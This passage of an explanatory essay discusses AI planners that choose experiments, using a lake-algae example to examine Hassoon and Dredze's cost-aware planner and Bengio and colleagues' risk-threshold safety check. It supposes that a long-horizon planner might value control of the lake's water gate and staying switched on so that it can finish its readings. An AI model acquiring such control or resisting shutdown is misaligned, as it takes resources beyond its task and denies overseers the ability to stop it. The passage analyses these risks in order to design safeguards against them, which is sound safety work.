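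Looking a few steps further ahead doesn't remove the problem, which recurs with longer series of tools. Hassoon and Dredze prove that for any fixed number of steps there is a problem with a slightly longer series of tools, on which the planner can waste any multiple of the resources needed. Within the planner's horizon, building the first tool uses resources and brings no benefit. Occasional random choices don't solve this either if there are enough useless tools to build by mistake.

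They then tried several planners on simulated logic circuits whose inner parts could be read only with the right tools. Their own planner, which estimates the resources needed to build everything required to answer the question, became confident of the correct answer in all 100 circuits. It used 9.2 units on average, including 6 on two tools. A planner that maximised information one step at a time could have built the same tools but built none. It used all 30 units it was allowed on weak readings and failed in all 100 circuits.

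Hassoon and Dredze designed these problems to expose the weakness, and they say they have not shown how common such long chains are in real science. Telescopes and particle accelerators suggest that some important questions do involve such chains. A laboratory that keeps paying for weak readings will have a good commercial reason to replace its one-step rule.

Under the same information score, a predictor that plans further ahead has more uses for the world. Hassoon and Dredze count data access, simulators and calibrated procedures as capabilities, along with physical instruments. For the lake, useful capabilities might include permanent sensors, the farms' fertiliser records and control of the gate that lets water in. A one-step rule would assign no value to owning any of them. A planner that looks years ahead might value them as means to its final goal, which is still a belief about algae.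 It might also value staying switched on, since its tools are useless if it shuts down before taking the last reading.

Giving the system a single question and a stopping point limits this pressure. Hassoon and Dredze's planner answers one question at the lowest cost and stops once it is confident enough. A system with that objective has no use for the lake once it has its answer, unlike one that tries to learn as much as possible about everything. But the stopping rule depends only on the system's own confidence, so a system with a wrong model can stop early with a wrong answer. For this reason, Hassoon and Dredze have an outside evaluator check the answers.

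### Who pays for the water

Planners of this kind already subtract cost or divide by it, and an ordinary budget might rule out the lake trial, but that depends on whose costs it includes. Suppose a fertiliser company offers to spread the nutrients for free, so that the trial costs the laboratory 2 units and the jars cost 3. The trial then gives 0.28 bits per unit and the jars 0.18. If two months without water cost the town 1,000 units, and the planner counts them, the trial falls to 0.0006 bits per unit and the planner prefers the jars. Hassoon and Dredze allow their cost term to include risk and regulatory burden as well as money, so the mathematics would let a designer add the town's losses.

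Adding them makes the system's goal partly about the world. Two experiments worth 0.56 bits each would no longer tie if one of them closed the water supply, because the score now depends on what happens to the town even when the system's beliefs about algae come out the same. By LawZero's definition, the system that spares the town is clearly goal-directed, but it is debatable whether the one that cuts off its water is. In a system that chooses experiments, avoiding goals about the environment can therefore conflict with keeping the environment safe.

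Bengio and colleagues address this by putting the concern for consequences in the safety check rather than the predictor. They describe the check as "intentionally consequence-sensitive". It belongs to the scaffold, where people can read the rule and argue about it. If there were only a penalty on the water, a sufficiently informative experiment could still justify the closure, whereas a threshold on the risk of harm blocks it however much anyone would learn.

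A limit on each experiment's risk doesn't limit the risk of the whole programme, though. Suppose the check allows any experiment with less than a 2% chance of lasting damage to the lake, and the system proposes 100 experiments with a 1% chance each. All of them pass, but if the risks are independent, the chance of lasting damage by the end is 63%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many acceptable steps can add up to a larger effect, and they suggest dividing a fixed budget of risk among them. To keep the whole programme below 2%, each of the 100 experiments could carry a risk of only about 0.02%, and the check would have to estimate risks that small reliably.

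Their check also compares the harm from releasing an answer with the harm from giving none, assuming that holding back is the cautious choice. They note that the threshold needs a separate analysis when this assumption fails. It may fail here, because the algae will return every summer until somebody finds out what feeds them.
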